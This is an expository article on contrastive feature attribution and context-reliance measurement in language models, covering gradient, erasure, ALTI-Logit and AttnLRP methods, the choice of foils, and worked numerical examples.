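# Contrastive feature attribution and the detection of context reliance in language models

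## Background: next-token prediction, attribution and contrast

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring the parts of its input. For a language model, each word or word fragment in the input gets a score for its influence on what the model wrote. Contrastive attribution explains why the model produced one word rather than a specified alternative. Researchers also measure context reliance, the degree to which an output depends on a particular part of the input, such as a document retrieved by a search system, by comparing the model's predictions with and without that part. Combining the two can link an answer to the evidence behind it. In a typical case from *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), someone finds an invented fact in a machine-written summary and wants to know whether it came from the source document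 or from the model's own earlier words.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. The model turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers that mix information between positions. In the last step, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, which gives each candidate next token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that every probability is positive and they add up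 to one.

Suppose that only three words could follow "Can you stop the dog from", with invented logits of 4 for "barking", 3 for "crying" and 2 for "walking". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these percentages, which is why Ferrando and colleagues note that logits have no absolute scale. A logit of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. Contrastive attribution relies on the gap between two logits, which determines the ratio of the two words' probabilities. Here, the gap of 1 makes "barking" e times as probable as "crying", whatever the third word's logit.

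To generate text, the model picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the input and runs again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Every generated token is an output at one step and an input at all later steps, which complicates attribution.

Nguyen illustrates the difficulty with a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If all preceding tokens can receive a score for the prediction of "noir", much of the credit correctly goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. But an analyst who wants to know which English word accounts for "noir" should get the answer "black". This requires scoring only the prompt and keeping the French words as fixed input. Nguyen measured the effect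 on 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset with OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available model. When all tokens were eligible, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a result as evidence that the prompt mattered little.

Diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over several passes instead of generating it from left to right. They have no single next token to explain, so the procedures that follow would need adapting to work on them.

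### Gradient and ablation

An attribution explains the prediction of one output token, called the target. The target is usually the token the model produced, but *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), a study with people who listened to stories, used the next word in the story because that was the word the listeners heard. When the tokenizer split that word, the study generally used the first fragment. Single-output attribution rates input tokens by their influence on the target's score alone. Most of the methods build on two basic ideas of influence.

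The first is the gradient, which measures how much the target's score would change if an input changed slightly. A word is discrete and cannot change slightly, but its embedding can. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the embedding, and a further step combines these rates into one attribution per token. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to compute attributions for every input token. However, the gradient only describes how the score behaves close to the actual input. If a token has already pushed the score to a level where it flattens out, a small change in the embedding barely affects the score, so a decisive token can receive an attribution near zero.

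The second idea is ablation. The analyst deletes or masks a token, runs the model again and records the change in the target's score. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, point out that ablation directly measures what the gradient approximates, but requires a new run for every piece of input tested. The altered sentence may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the change in score reflects the unusual input rather than the loss of the token.

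Ablating one token at a time can also miss the influence of redundant tokens. If two words in a passage both reveal that a character is a woman, deleting either one may leave the model's choice of pronoun unchanged, and the method would then assign no influence to either. Ferrando and colleagues write that a token has no influence if removing it leaves the target's score unchanged, which seems too strong.

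The choice of score also matters. The study of story listeners used the raw logit for its gradient methods and the probability for ablation, and the two can behave differently because a probability also depends on the logits of all the other candidates. Ferrando and colleagues add that popular attribution methods often disagree, and that two of the best known, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are provably unreliable in realistic settings for predicting how a model would respond to a changed input. An attribution score is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about influence.

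### Rather than what?

Even an accurate single-output attribution can be uninformative, because many factors influence the prediction of each token. Yin and Neubig show this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Single-output methods usually attribute the prediction mostly to the token just before it, here "from". That is accurate, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

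Yin and Neubig therefore name a foil, an alternative output token to contrast with the target, and score the input by its influence on the difference between the two. When the foil is "crying", "dog" stands out because dogs typically bark rather than cry. When the foil is "walking", "stop" stands out because it favours an activity that someone might object to.

Contrastive feature attribution draws on the work of the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose 1990 article *Contrastive Explanation* starts from the view that to explain a phenomenon is to give its cause. But any event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person who asked. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", even when the speaker leaves out the second half, and that which cause explains the event depends on that second half, called the foil. A drought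 may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has one when a neighbour with the same drought does not. The government's failure to store food might explain that difference.

Lipton proposes that an explanatory cause is one that made a difference between the fact and the foil. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford sent none. Lewis's good friends at Monash do not explain it, because he had good friends at Oxford too. In the sentence about the dog, "from" is like those friends: it supports "barking" and "walking" alike, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels its contribution.

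Lipton also rejects a rival account in which we explain the fact and then note that the fact ruled out the foil. This account would give the same explanation for every incompatible foil. Single-output attribution has the same defect because it produces one set of scores, whichever alternative the reader has in mind.

People seldom state the foil. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that this was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners infer the foil. About 200 participants, in four groups, read 15 short scenes. One group chose the foil that a questioner had in mind, and the other groups judged what would happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what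 could have happened instead. Choices of foil correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.58 and 0.62 for the other two judgements).

Four language models did the same task. The most common choice of foil matched the human one in 12 of 15 scenes for the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, and in 5 for the worst. Fifteen scenes is a small sample, but the practical lesson does not depend on the exact numbers. Contrastive attribution does not infer what the reader meant, so the analyst has to supply the foil, and a poor choice produces a correct answer to the wrong question.

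Contrastive attribution returns scores for the text as it stands, whereas counterfactual editing, with which it is easily confused, looks for a new text that would make the model give the other output. For example, MiCE, the system presented in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020), rewrote a letter so that its author would meet the guests at home "on foot" instead of at the train station, and the model's answer to how they would travel changed from "by train" to "on foot". Ross and colleagues reasonably call such edits contrastive, since each aims at a particular alternative. Ablation also alters the input, but only to measure a score.

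### Two outputs or two inputs

So far the comparison has been between two outputs for one input. To measure context reliance, one compares the same output with and without the context in the input. Context here means the part of the input whose influence is being measured, such as the sentences before the one being translated. Researchers call both comparisons "contrastive", which can be confusing.

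*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an example. A model translates into French a question about whether some people are at the hotel. French has two words for "they", the feminine "elles" and the masculine "ils". Given the preceding sentences, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?"

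One can compare two outputs by keeping those sentences in place and asking why the model chose "elles" rather than "ils". This identifies the input tokens that favour the feminine form. One can also compare two inputs by keeping the word "elles", removing the preceding sentences and measuring how far its probability falls, which shows how much the context mattered for this word. Neither comparison can replace the other, because a large fall in probability does not reveal which of the preceding words was responsible, and a contrastive attribution may well assign importance to a word in the current sentence and none to the context. Sarti and colleagues first compare inputs to find the words that depend on the context, then compare outputs to trace each of them to its source.

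Lipton's account fits the second comparison particularly well. He likens contrastive explanation to a controlled experiment, in which two cases differ in only one circumstance, and he remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, which is impossible. A language model comes close to this ideal, since one can run the same model on the same text and change only the context. When the comparison is between two outputs of a single run, there is no second case to inspect, and Lipton concedes that his account works less smoothly there. What "made the difference" then depends partly on the attribution method.

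Comparing two inputs is difficult when they lead the model to order its words differently. Without the preceding sentences, the model in the French example would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?", so comparing the two translations position by position would pair "Sont" with "Ils", which is not informative. Forced decoding solves this problem by making a model score a given text token by token instead of writing its own. Sarti and colleagues feed "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?" to the model without the context and record the probability it assigns to each token. This is possible because the model produces a probability for every vocabulary entry at every step, including entries it would not have picked. After the forced beginning "Sont-", the model's most probable next token without context is "ils", so at that position the two conditions differ only in the gender of the pronoun.

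A correct answer does not by itself show that the model used its context. The model may have used parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights without finding it in the input. For example, a model uses parametric knowledge when it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without being given a document. Ferrando and colleagues report one influential interpretation in which certain layers may store this knowledge like a memory, with some weights detecting patterns in the text and others adding associated content to the prediction.

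The problem is acute in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. If a fetched page states that Paris is the capital and the model answers "Paris", the page may have contributed a great deal or nothing. To find out, one can remove the page and score the same answer again.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation of a model's output can be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if it matches what people regard as the relevant evidence, and faithful if it matches what actually influenced the model. Suppose an earlier sentence refers to a character as "she", and the model later produces a feminine pronoun for that character. Attributing the pronoun to the earlier "she" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model produced the feminine form only because it was more frequent in the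 training data.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against treating evidence that an explanation is convincing as evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is mistaken. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Confusing the two properties can cause harm. A judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

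Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Faithfulness must therefore be tested indirectly, for example by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

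Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so there will always be an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

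## How the difference between two outputs is attributed to the input

The word after "Can you stop the dog from" has to be grammatical, suit a dog and name something a person might want to stop. Single-output attribution combines the evidence for all of this into one number per input token, so a reader who sees a high score for "from" and a lower one for "dog" cannot tell what either word was evidence for.

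Yin and Neubig argue that this problem makes the same attribution methods less informative for language models than for text classifiers. A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has only two outputs, so explaining why it chose "positive" also explains why it did not choose "negative". A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and part of speech, number, tense and meaning all affect the choice.

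### Three contrastive formulas

Yin and Neubig changed three existing methods in the same way, replacing the target's score with the target's score minus the foil's.

In the table below, T(x) is the model's score for the target given the input x, and F(x) is its score for the foil. e(i) is the embedding of token i. The gradient gT(i) lists the rates at which T(x) changes with each number in that embedding, and gF(i) lists the same rates for F(x). L1 is the sum of the absolute values in a list, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

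| Method | Single-output score of token i | Contrastive score of token i |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | L1[ gT(i) ] | L1[ gT(i) − gF(i) ] |
| Gradient × input | gT(i) · e(i) | [ gT(i) − gF(i) ] · e(i) |
| Input erasure | T(x) − T(x without i) | [ T(x) − T(x without i) ] − [ F(x) − F(x without i) ] |

The gradient norm measures how much a small change to a token's embedding would move the gap between target and foil, in either direction. Gradient times input also takes the embedding itself into account, and its scores can be positive or negative. A positive score means the token favours the target over the foil, and a negative score means the reverse. The signs have the same meaning for erasure, which is a form of ablation.

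Gradient times input and erasure are closely related. Yin and Neubig erase a token by setting its embedding to zero. If the model's score changed at a constant rate as the embedding moved from its actual value to zero, the gradient multiplied by the embedding would equal the change that erasure measures. When the two methods disagree, the rate must vary, so the gradient at the actual embedding poorly predicts the effect of erasing the token.

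The contrastive gradient methods require hardly any extra code. The analyst subtracts the foil's logit from the target's and backpropagates from that difference instead of from the target's logit.

### The dog example in numbers

The next table lists logits a model might assign to three candidate words, first with the full sentence and then with one word erased. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

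| Input | barking | crying | walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Without "from" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Without "dog" | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Without "stop" | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The erasure formulas turn these logits into the following scores, with "barking" as the target.

| Erased word | "barking" alone | "barking" rather than "crying" | "barking" rather than "walking" |
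|---|---|---|---|
| from | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| stop | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Removing "from" lowers the logit of "barking" from 8.0 to 3.0, which gives "from" the highest single-output score, 5.0. But removing it also lowers the logits of "crying" and "walking" by 5.0. Because "from" raises all three logits equally, its score against either foil is 5.0 − 5.0 = 0.

Erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 2.5 and leaves "crying" unchanged, so "dog" scores 2.5 when "crying" is the foil. Erasing "dog" also lowers "walking" by 0.5, since dogs also walk, so its score against "walking" is 2.0. Erasing "stop" lowers "barking" and "crying" by 1.0 each, so its score against "crying" is 0. But it raises "walking" by 0.5, so its score against "walking" is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. "Dog" still scores higher than "stop" against "walking", but "stop" now matters a good deal, although it had no effect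 on the choice between "barking" and "crying".

One can also calculate the score by comparing the gap between the two logits before and after the erasure. The logit for "barking" is 2.0 higher than the logit for "crying" with the full sentence and 0.5 lower without "dog", a change of 2.5. The gaps are worth recording along with the scores because they show whether erasing a word would reverse the model's preference, as erasing "dog" does here.

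A word with a contrastive score of zero can still affect the output. Without "from", for example, none of the three verbs would be a likely continuation. The score also combines support for the target with suppression of the foil. "Stop" has a score of 1.5 against "walking", of which 1.0 comes from raising "barking" and 0.5 from lowering "walking". An analyst who cares about the difference has to report the two parts separately.

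Finally, the scores do not add up to the gap. They total 2.5 against "crying", where the gap is 2.0, and 3.5 against "walking", where it is 1.5. Erasure measures each word's effect with all the others in place, so the effects need not sum to the gap. The later methods described below try to divide up the gap itself.

### Why the logit difference

Yin and Neubig's formulas work with any score that the model assigns to a token, and the analyst has to decide which one to use. The logit difference is convenient because it determines the ratio of the two probabilities. Softmax divides e^T and e^F, where T and F are the two logits, by the same sum Z, which cancels:

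P(target) / P(foil) = e^T / e^F = e^(T − F)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log [ P(target) / P(foil) ] = T − F

The logit difference is therefore the log-odds of the target against the foil, and no other token's logit affects it. In the example, a gap of 2.0 makes "barking" about 7.4 times as probable as "crying". Without "dog", the gap is −0.5, which makes "crying" about 1.6 times as probable as "barking".

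This interpretation helps researchers judge whether a gap is worth explaining. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models' mistakes on standard benchmarks by attributing the logit gap between the wrong token and a correct alternative. They kept only pairs with a gap of more than 1, or odds of more than about 2.7 to 1. They note that changing a model's numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5, so a smaller gap might be partly an artefact of rounding.

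A difference between probabilities behaves quite differently:

P(target) − P(foil) = (e^T − e^F) / Z

The difference between two probabilities still depends on Z, to which every token in the vocabulary contributes. Suppose the example has a fourth candidate, a question mark. Its logit is 0 with the full sentence and when either "dog" or "stop" is removed, but 8.0 when "from" is removed, because "Can you stop the dog" is a complete question. With the full sentence, "barking" has a probability of about 74 per cent and "crying" about 10 per cent, a difference of 64 percentage points. Without "from", the question mark takes almost all the probability, and the difference shrinks to about half a percentage point.

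Erasure scores based on the probability difference between "barking" and "crying" would then be 0.63 for "from", 0.79 for "dog" and 0.23 for "stop", whereas the corresponding scores based on logits are 0, 2.5 and 0. With probabilities, the contributions of "from" and "stop" no longer cancel, and "from" is again near the top although it does not favour "barking" over "crying". The probability difference would suit someone who wanted to know what made "barking" likely in absolute terms as well as likelier than "crying", but the contrastive method was meant to separate those two things.

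Log-probabilities can be used in place of logits. Since log P(target) = T − log Z and log P(foil) = F − log Z, the log Z terms cancel when the second is subtracted from the first, which leaves T − F. This is useful when a model's provider reveals only log-probabilities.

The same algebra shows that single-output attribution, when applied to a log-probability, uses the whole vocabulary as the foil. With gradient times input, each input token's score equals the average of its contrastive scores against every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives to each vocabulary token.

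Gradient methods also have trouble explaining probabilities close to 1. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a token's probability p changes with its own logit at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is only about 0.01 when p is 99 per cent and shrinks further as p approaches 1, so gradient-based scores shrink too. The paper therefore removes the final softmax and explains logits. If the probability itself must be explained, it suggests first dividing all the logits by a number greater than 1, which flattens the distribution, but it does not test this.

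### When subtracting two explanations is enough

With gradient times input or erasure, an analyst can get the contrastive explanation by subtracting the foil's single-output explanation from the target's. This works for gradient times input because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and multiplying by the embedding preserves this. The erasure formula in the table is itself one single-output score minus another. In the example, "stop" scores 1.0 for "barking" and −0.5 for "walking", so its contrastive score is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5.

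An analyst who stores single-output scores for ten candidate words can calculate the contrastive scores for any of the 45 pairs among them by subtraction, without running the model again. The contrastive scores therefore contain no information beyond what is in the two single-output explanations together. Contrastive attribution only selects a foil and removes what the two explanations share.

Subtracting the foil's gradient norm from the target's does not give the norm of the contrastive gradient, because taking absolute values is not a linear operation. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that the gradient for some token was (3, 1) for the target and (1, 3) for the foil. Both norms are 4, so subtracting them gives 0, which wrongly suggests that the token has no effect on the choice. The gradient of the difference is (2, −2), which has a norm of 4, so the token matters a lot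 to the contrast. An analyst who wants to reuse stored results therefore needs to store the gradients themselves and take the norm after subtracting.

Absolute values also discard the sign. If the analyst swaps target and foil, the gradient changes from (2, −2) to (−2, 2), but its norm stays the same. The scores for "Why 'barking' rather than 'walking'?" are therefore identical to those for the reverse question. Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of their user study for this reason, because participants had to predict which of two words the model preferred.

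The choice of norm matters when a word consists of several tokens. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm (the sum of squares) in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. With either norm, the token scores add up to a score for the word. They don't with the ordinary L2 norm, which takes the square root of the sum of squares.

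### ALTI-Logit: adding up contributions layer by layer

Decomposition methods are designed to divide the difference between two logits among the parts of the model and the input that produced it. They rely on the structure of the transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2 and most later language models.

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention block computes a weight for each position in the text that it can access from the current one, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running vector at each position that starts as the token's embedding. The final vector at the last position is therefore the sum of the last token's embedding and the outputs of all the attention blocks and MLPs at that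 position.

A token's logit is this final vector multiplied by that token's column in the output matrix, so the logit also splits into one amount for the embedding and one for each block. To contrast the target with the foil, as Tan and colleagues show, one uses the target's column minus the foil's. Anything in the final vector that raises both logits equally then cancels out.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) builds on this split with a method called ALTI-Logit. The method divides the logit among the blocks, then divides each attention block's share among the positions it drew on. Attention is not linear, because its weights depend on the input. But if the weights are treated as constants, along with the standard deviation by which the model rescales its vectors before each block, the attention block's output becomes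 a sum with one term per position. Multiplying each term by the target's column gives the amount that position added to the logit in that layer.

After a few layers, the vector at a given position no longer represents only its own token, because earlier attention blocks have mixed in information from others. The simpler method, which Ferrando and colleagues call Logit, ignores this mixing and credits each amount to the token at that position. ALTI-Logit estimates the mixture using a table of proportions for each layer. The table records how much of each position's new vector came from each position in the layer below, and each row adds up to 1. Multiplying these tables together across layers gives the share of every original input token in every intermediate vector.

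Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the last step with the input "Once upon a" and the prediction "time". In one layer, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". "Upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution in that layer is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The score of "upon" is the sum of its contributions over all layers. A token's contrastive score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil.

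Ferrando and colleagues asked why GPT-2 Small continued "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have". ALTI-Logit traced the difference mainly to "report", the noun that determines the verb's form, and showed in which layers "report" had increased it. The contrastive gradient and erasure methods did not single out "report" in this example and gave conflicting results.

ALTI-Logit's main gap is that it measures how much each MLP at the last position adds to the logit but does not trace that amount back to the input. The token scores alone therefore do not add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues write the logit as the sum of the token scores and the MLP contributions, leaving aside the constant terms that the model adds in each layer.

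The MLPs also respond to the input. Ferrando and colleagues found one MLP component that raised the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" relative to "movies" after "William described this". The effect depends on the word "this", but ALTI-Logit gives the word no credit for it. A low token score may therefore mean that the token had little influence, or that its influence passed through an MLP. An analyst who uses ALTI-Logit should check how much of the gap between the two outputs the MLPs account for before drawing conclusions from the token scores.

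### AttnLRP: passing the difference backwards

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, traces the difference through the MLPs as well. It is a variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a family of methods that researchers first used on image-recognition networks. LRP starts at the output with the quantity to be explained, here T − F, which is called relevance, and works backwards through the network. Each unit distributes the relevance it receives among the units that fed into it, until the relevance reaches the input embeddings. A token's score is the sum of the relevance values across its embedding.

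The guiding principle is conservation, meaning total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. If it does, the token scores add up to the logit difference, so a token with a score of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of a difference of 2.0. Different operations in the network need different rules to conserve relevance.

For a linear step, where a unit adds up weighted inputs, the rule is proportional. If a unit's value of 6 is the sum of 4 from one input and 2 from another, and the unit holds a relevance of 3, the inputs receive 2 and 1. In symbols, the relevance of input i is

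R(i) = Σ over j of [ x(i) w(i,j) / z(j) ] × R(j)

where x(i) is the input's value, w(i,j) is its weight in unit j, z(j) is the unit's total and R(j) is the unit's relevance. In practice one adds a tiny constant to z(j) to avoid dividing by zero. An input that pulled against the total receives relevance of the opposite sign.

An activation function, the non-linear step inside an MLP, has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through it. This rule lets LRP continue through the MLP blocks where ALTI-Logit stops. Relevance also passes unchanged through the rescaling step before each block, because LRP treats the standard deviation as a constant. At this step, ordinary gradient times input assigns almost nothing to the vector being rescaled as a whole, even though the prediction depends on it. Doubling every number in the vector leaves the rescaled vector almost the same, so the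 gradient in that direction is close to zero.

Attention requires a rule for products, since the model multiplies attention weights by the information from each position. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers treated the weights as constants, as ALTI-Logit does, and passed all the relevance to the information. This explains what the model took from a position, but not why it attended to that position. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor, and propagates the weights' half back to the vectors that the model compared to compute them. A word that helped the model find the right place in a document can therefore receive relevance even if it contributed no content.

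On the way, this relevance has to cross another softmax, the one that turns the results of those comparisons into attention weights. If x(i) is the result for position i, s(i) the resulting weight and R(i) the relevance of that weight, AttnLRP passes back

x(i) × [ R(i) − s(i) × (sum of R over all positions) ]

This rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend it by pointing out that softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not depend on the inputs, and the relevance of that part cannot be passed back to them. They also gave a model a passage on Mount Everest, asked how high an expedition had climbed in 1922, and attributed one token of the correct answer. AttnLRP gave relevance scores between −4 and 4, while two rules that keep the total relevance constant gave scores as large as about ±10^15, which looked like random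 noise. Those rules can assign relevance to an input whose value is zero, and the next step backwards then divides by that zero.

AttnLRP scores therefore add up to the logit difference only approximately, and the constant terms in a model's layers also absorb some relevance. To test software for ordinary LRP, Arras and colleagues set all the constant terms to zero and check whether the token scores add up to the explained logit, as they should. If they don't, the program contains a mistake.

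Arras and colleagues also show that one can compute AttnLRP as a modified version of gradient times input. For a product ab, the gradient with respect to a is b, so plain gradient times input assigns ab to a. It also assigns ab to b, so the total is twice the value of the product. They split the product into two halves and treat one half as a constant when computing gradients. The product keeps its value, but each factor now receives ½ab, as the AttnLRP rule requires. Similar changes to a few other operations yield the remaining rules. In their tests, this method was between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

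Subtraction works for AttnLRP too, because its modified backward pass is still linear in its starting value. Running the pass on T − F gives the same scores as running it on each logit and subtracting the results, apart from the effect of the small stabilising constants.

### What each method costs

A forward pass runs the model once on an input, and a backward pass computes gradients or relevance from the output to the input. The table gives the number of passes for one target and one foil, and the extra work for each additional foil.

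| Method | Passes for an input of n tokens | Each further foil |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 backward |
| Input erasure | n + 1 forward | none |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward | repeat the final multiplications |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 backward |

Erasure needs no extra passes for further foils because each run already produces logits for the entire vocabulary. It takes little computation for a seven-word question like the one about the dog, but for long inputs it soon requires more than any other method in the table. One of the benchmarks that Tan and colleagues used, which tests models on extended tasks with software tools, had an average input of 12,374 tokens. Erasing each token in turn would take over 12,000 forward passes for a single error, whereas AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

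Methods that erase many combinations of tokens can detect redundant evidence, which erasing one token at a time may miss, but they require even more computation. Achtibat and colleagues ran one such method, KernelSHAP, with 2,000 samples per explanation on image-recognition models, but left it out of their tests on large language models because of the computation required.

Besides the number of passes, the methods differ in how much memory they need and how much work they take to implement. A backward pass requires the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory on a long input. Storing only some of them and recomputing the rest saves memory but requires a second forward pass. Erasure needs no stored results, so it can run wherever the model fits in memory. ALTI-Logit's second forward pass combines attention weights and model parameters, and its code has to be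 written to suit the model's architecture. Ferrando and colleagues wrote it for GPT-2 and two similar families of models. Arras and colleagues extended it to the Llama family, but not to BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in a text, because the different order of operations in BERT's layers would have required a substantial redesign.

The amount of computation also rises when the analyst wants more than token scores. One backward pass of AttnLRP gives the relevance of each intermediate vector, but not how much of it came from each vector in the layer above. Tracing those connections takes a separate backward calculation for every vector of interest. Tan and colleagues made this feasible on long inputs by processing many vectors in parallel and ignoring those with little relevance.

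Gradient methods, ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP require access to the model's internal computations. For a commercial model available only through an API, erasure may be the only option, and it has to delete words from the text instead of zeroing their embeddings. The provider must also return log-probabilities for both the target and the foil.

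## Choosing the alternative output, with model errors as the example

Every method described so far takes the foil as given. The table lists the main options and the question that each one asks.

| Foil | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal grammatical pair | "themselves" rather than "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping" | Which words enforce the grammatical rule? |
| Runner-up | "barking" rather than "walking" | What put the model's first choice ahead of its second? |
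| Correct answer | a comma rather than "and", after the user has banned commas | What led the model to make the mistake? |
| Output without the context | "elles" rather than "ils" | What in the context changed the output? |
| Set of tokens | "he" rather than any feminine pronoun | What decides between two kinds of word? |

A minimal grammatical pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. BLiMP, a public dataset, contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs in English. Grammar determines which word should decide between the two sentences. For example, the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself". Yin and Neubig therefore used BLiMP to check whether attribution methods find the deciding word. Ungrammatical foils like "herself" are less useful for explaining everyday output, because a competent model may never have come close to choosing them.

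The runner-up is the model's second most probable token. An analyst can use it without knowing the right answer, but it may be a synonym of the target or the same word in another form. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "black", "Black" and "BLACK", and a contrast between two of them explains only the capitalization. Contrasting "big" with "large" explains the choice of wording, not why the model described something as big. An analyst interested in meaning can instead use the most probable token that differs in meaning from the target.

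Yin and Neubig chose some of the foils for their user study by looking for pairs of words that GPT-2 mistakes for each other. For each pair, they measured how much probability the model gave the second word where the text had the first, and the first where the text had the second, then used the lower figure as the pair's score. A pair would score low if the model often mistook a rare word for a common one but hardly ever made the reverse mistake.

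### Contrasting with a set

A set of foils suits questions about categories, such as why the model wrote a masculine pronoun rather than a feminine one. If the foils have logits F1, F2 and so on, the log-odds of the target against the whole set are

T − log( e^F1 + e^F2 + … )

In the invented example from the previous section, "barking" has a logit of 8.0, "crying" 6.0 and "walking" 6.5, so the gap between "barking" and the other two together is about 1.0. Erasing "dog" changes the gap to −1.2, and erasing "stop" changes it to −0.1. The resulting scores are about 2.2 for "dog", 1.2 for "stop" and 0 for "from". Each non-zero score lies between the word's scores against the two separate foils, and is closer to its score against "walking", the more probable foil. The same formula can pool synonyms and spelling variants in the target as well as the foil.

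Yin and Neubig computed contrastive scores for GPT-2 on 500 sentences per target, using the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils, and then grouped foils with similar scores. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself", "hers" and capitalised variants. For "black", one group was mostly colours and another was mostly words such as "Asian", "English" and "European". GPT-2 apparently relies on different evidence to choose "black" over "green" than to choose it over "Asian", so a single set containing both kinds of word would mix two explanations.

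### Words and answers of several tokens

The contrastive formulas compare two tokens at one position, but many words consist of several tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Manchester" into "Man" and "chester", and "Manila" into "Man" and "ila". Because the first tokens are identical, the analyst has to force the model to write "Man" and then compare "chester" with "ila". If the foil is "London", the words differ at the first token, but the logit of "Man" also reflects the chances of "Manila" and every other word that starts with that token.

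The usual solution is to score the whole word by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses this sum for targets of several tokens, and the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. When the foil's score is subtracted from the target's, any opening tokens they share cancel out. Adding logits instead would not work, because the model normalises them separately at each step, and the normalising terms no longer cancel once the two words diverge.

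Each additional token can only lower the total, so a longer foil is at a disadvantage. This distorts the gap more than the erasure scores, because erasure compares the same two words before and after the change.

Whole answers present a further problem because they usually differ in wording as well as in substance. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) avoided this with a template. The model read a list of invented facts, such as "every jelpus is a tumpus", and had to decide which of two categories a character belonged to. The target was the correct answer sentence and the foil was the same sentence with the other category, so only the category could contribute to the difference.

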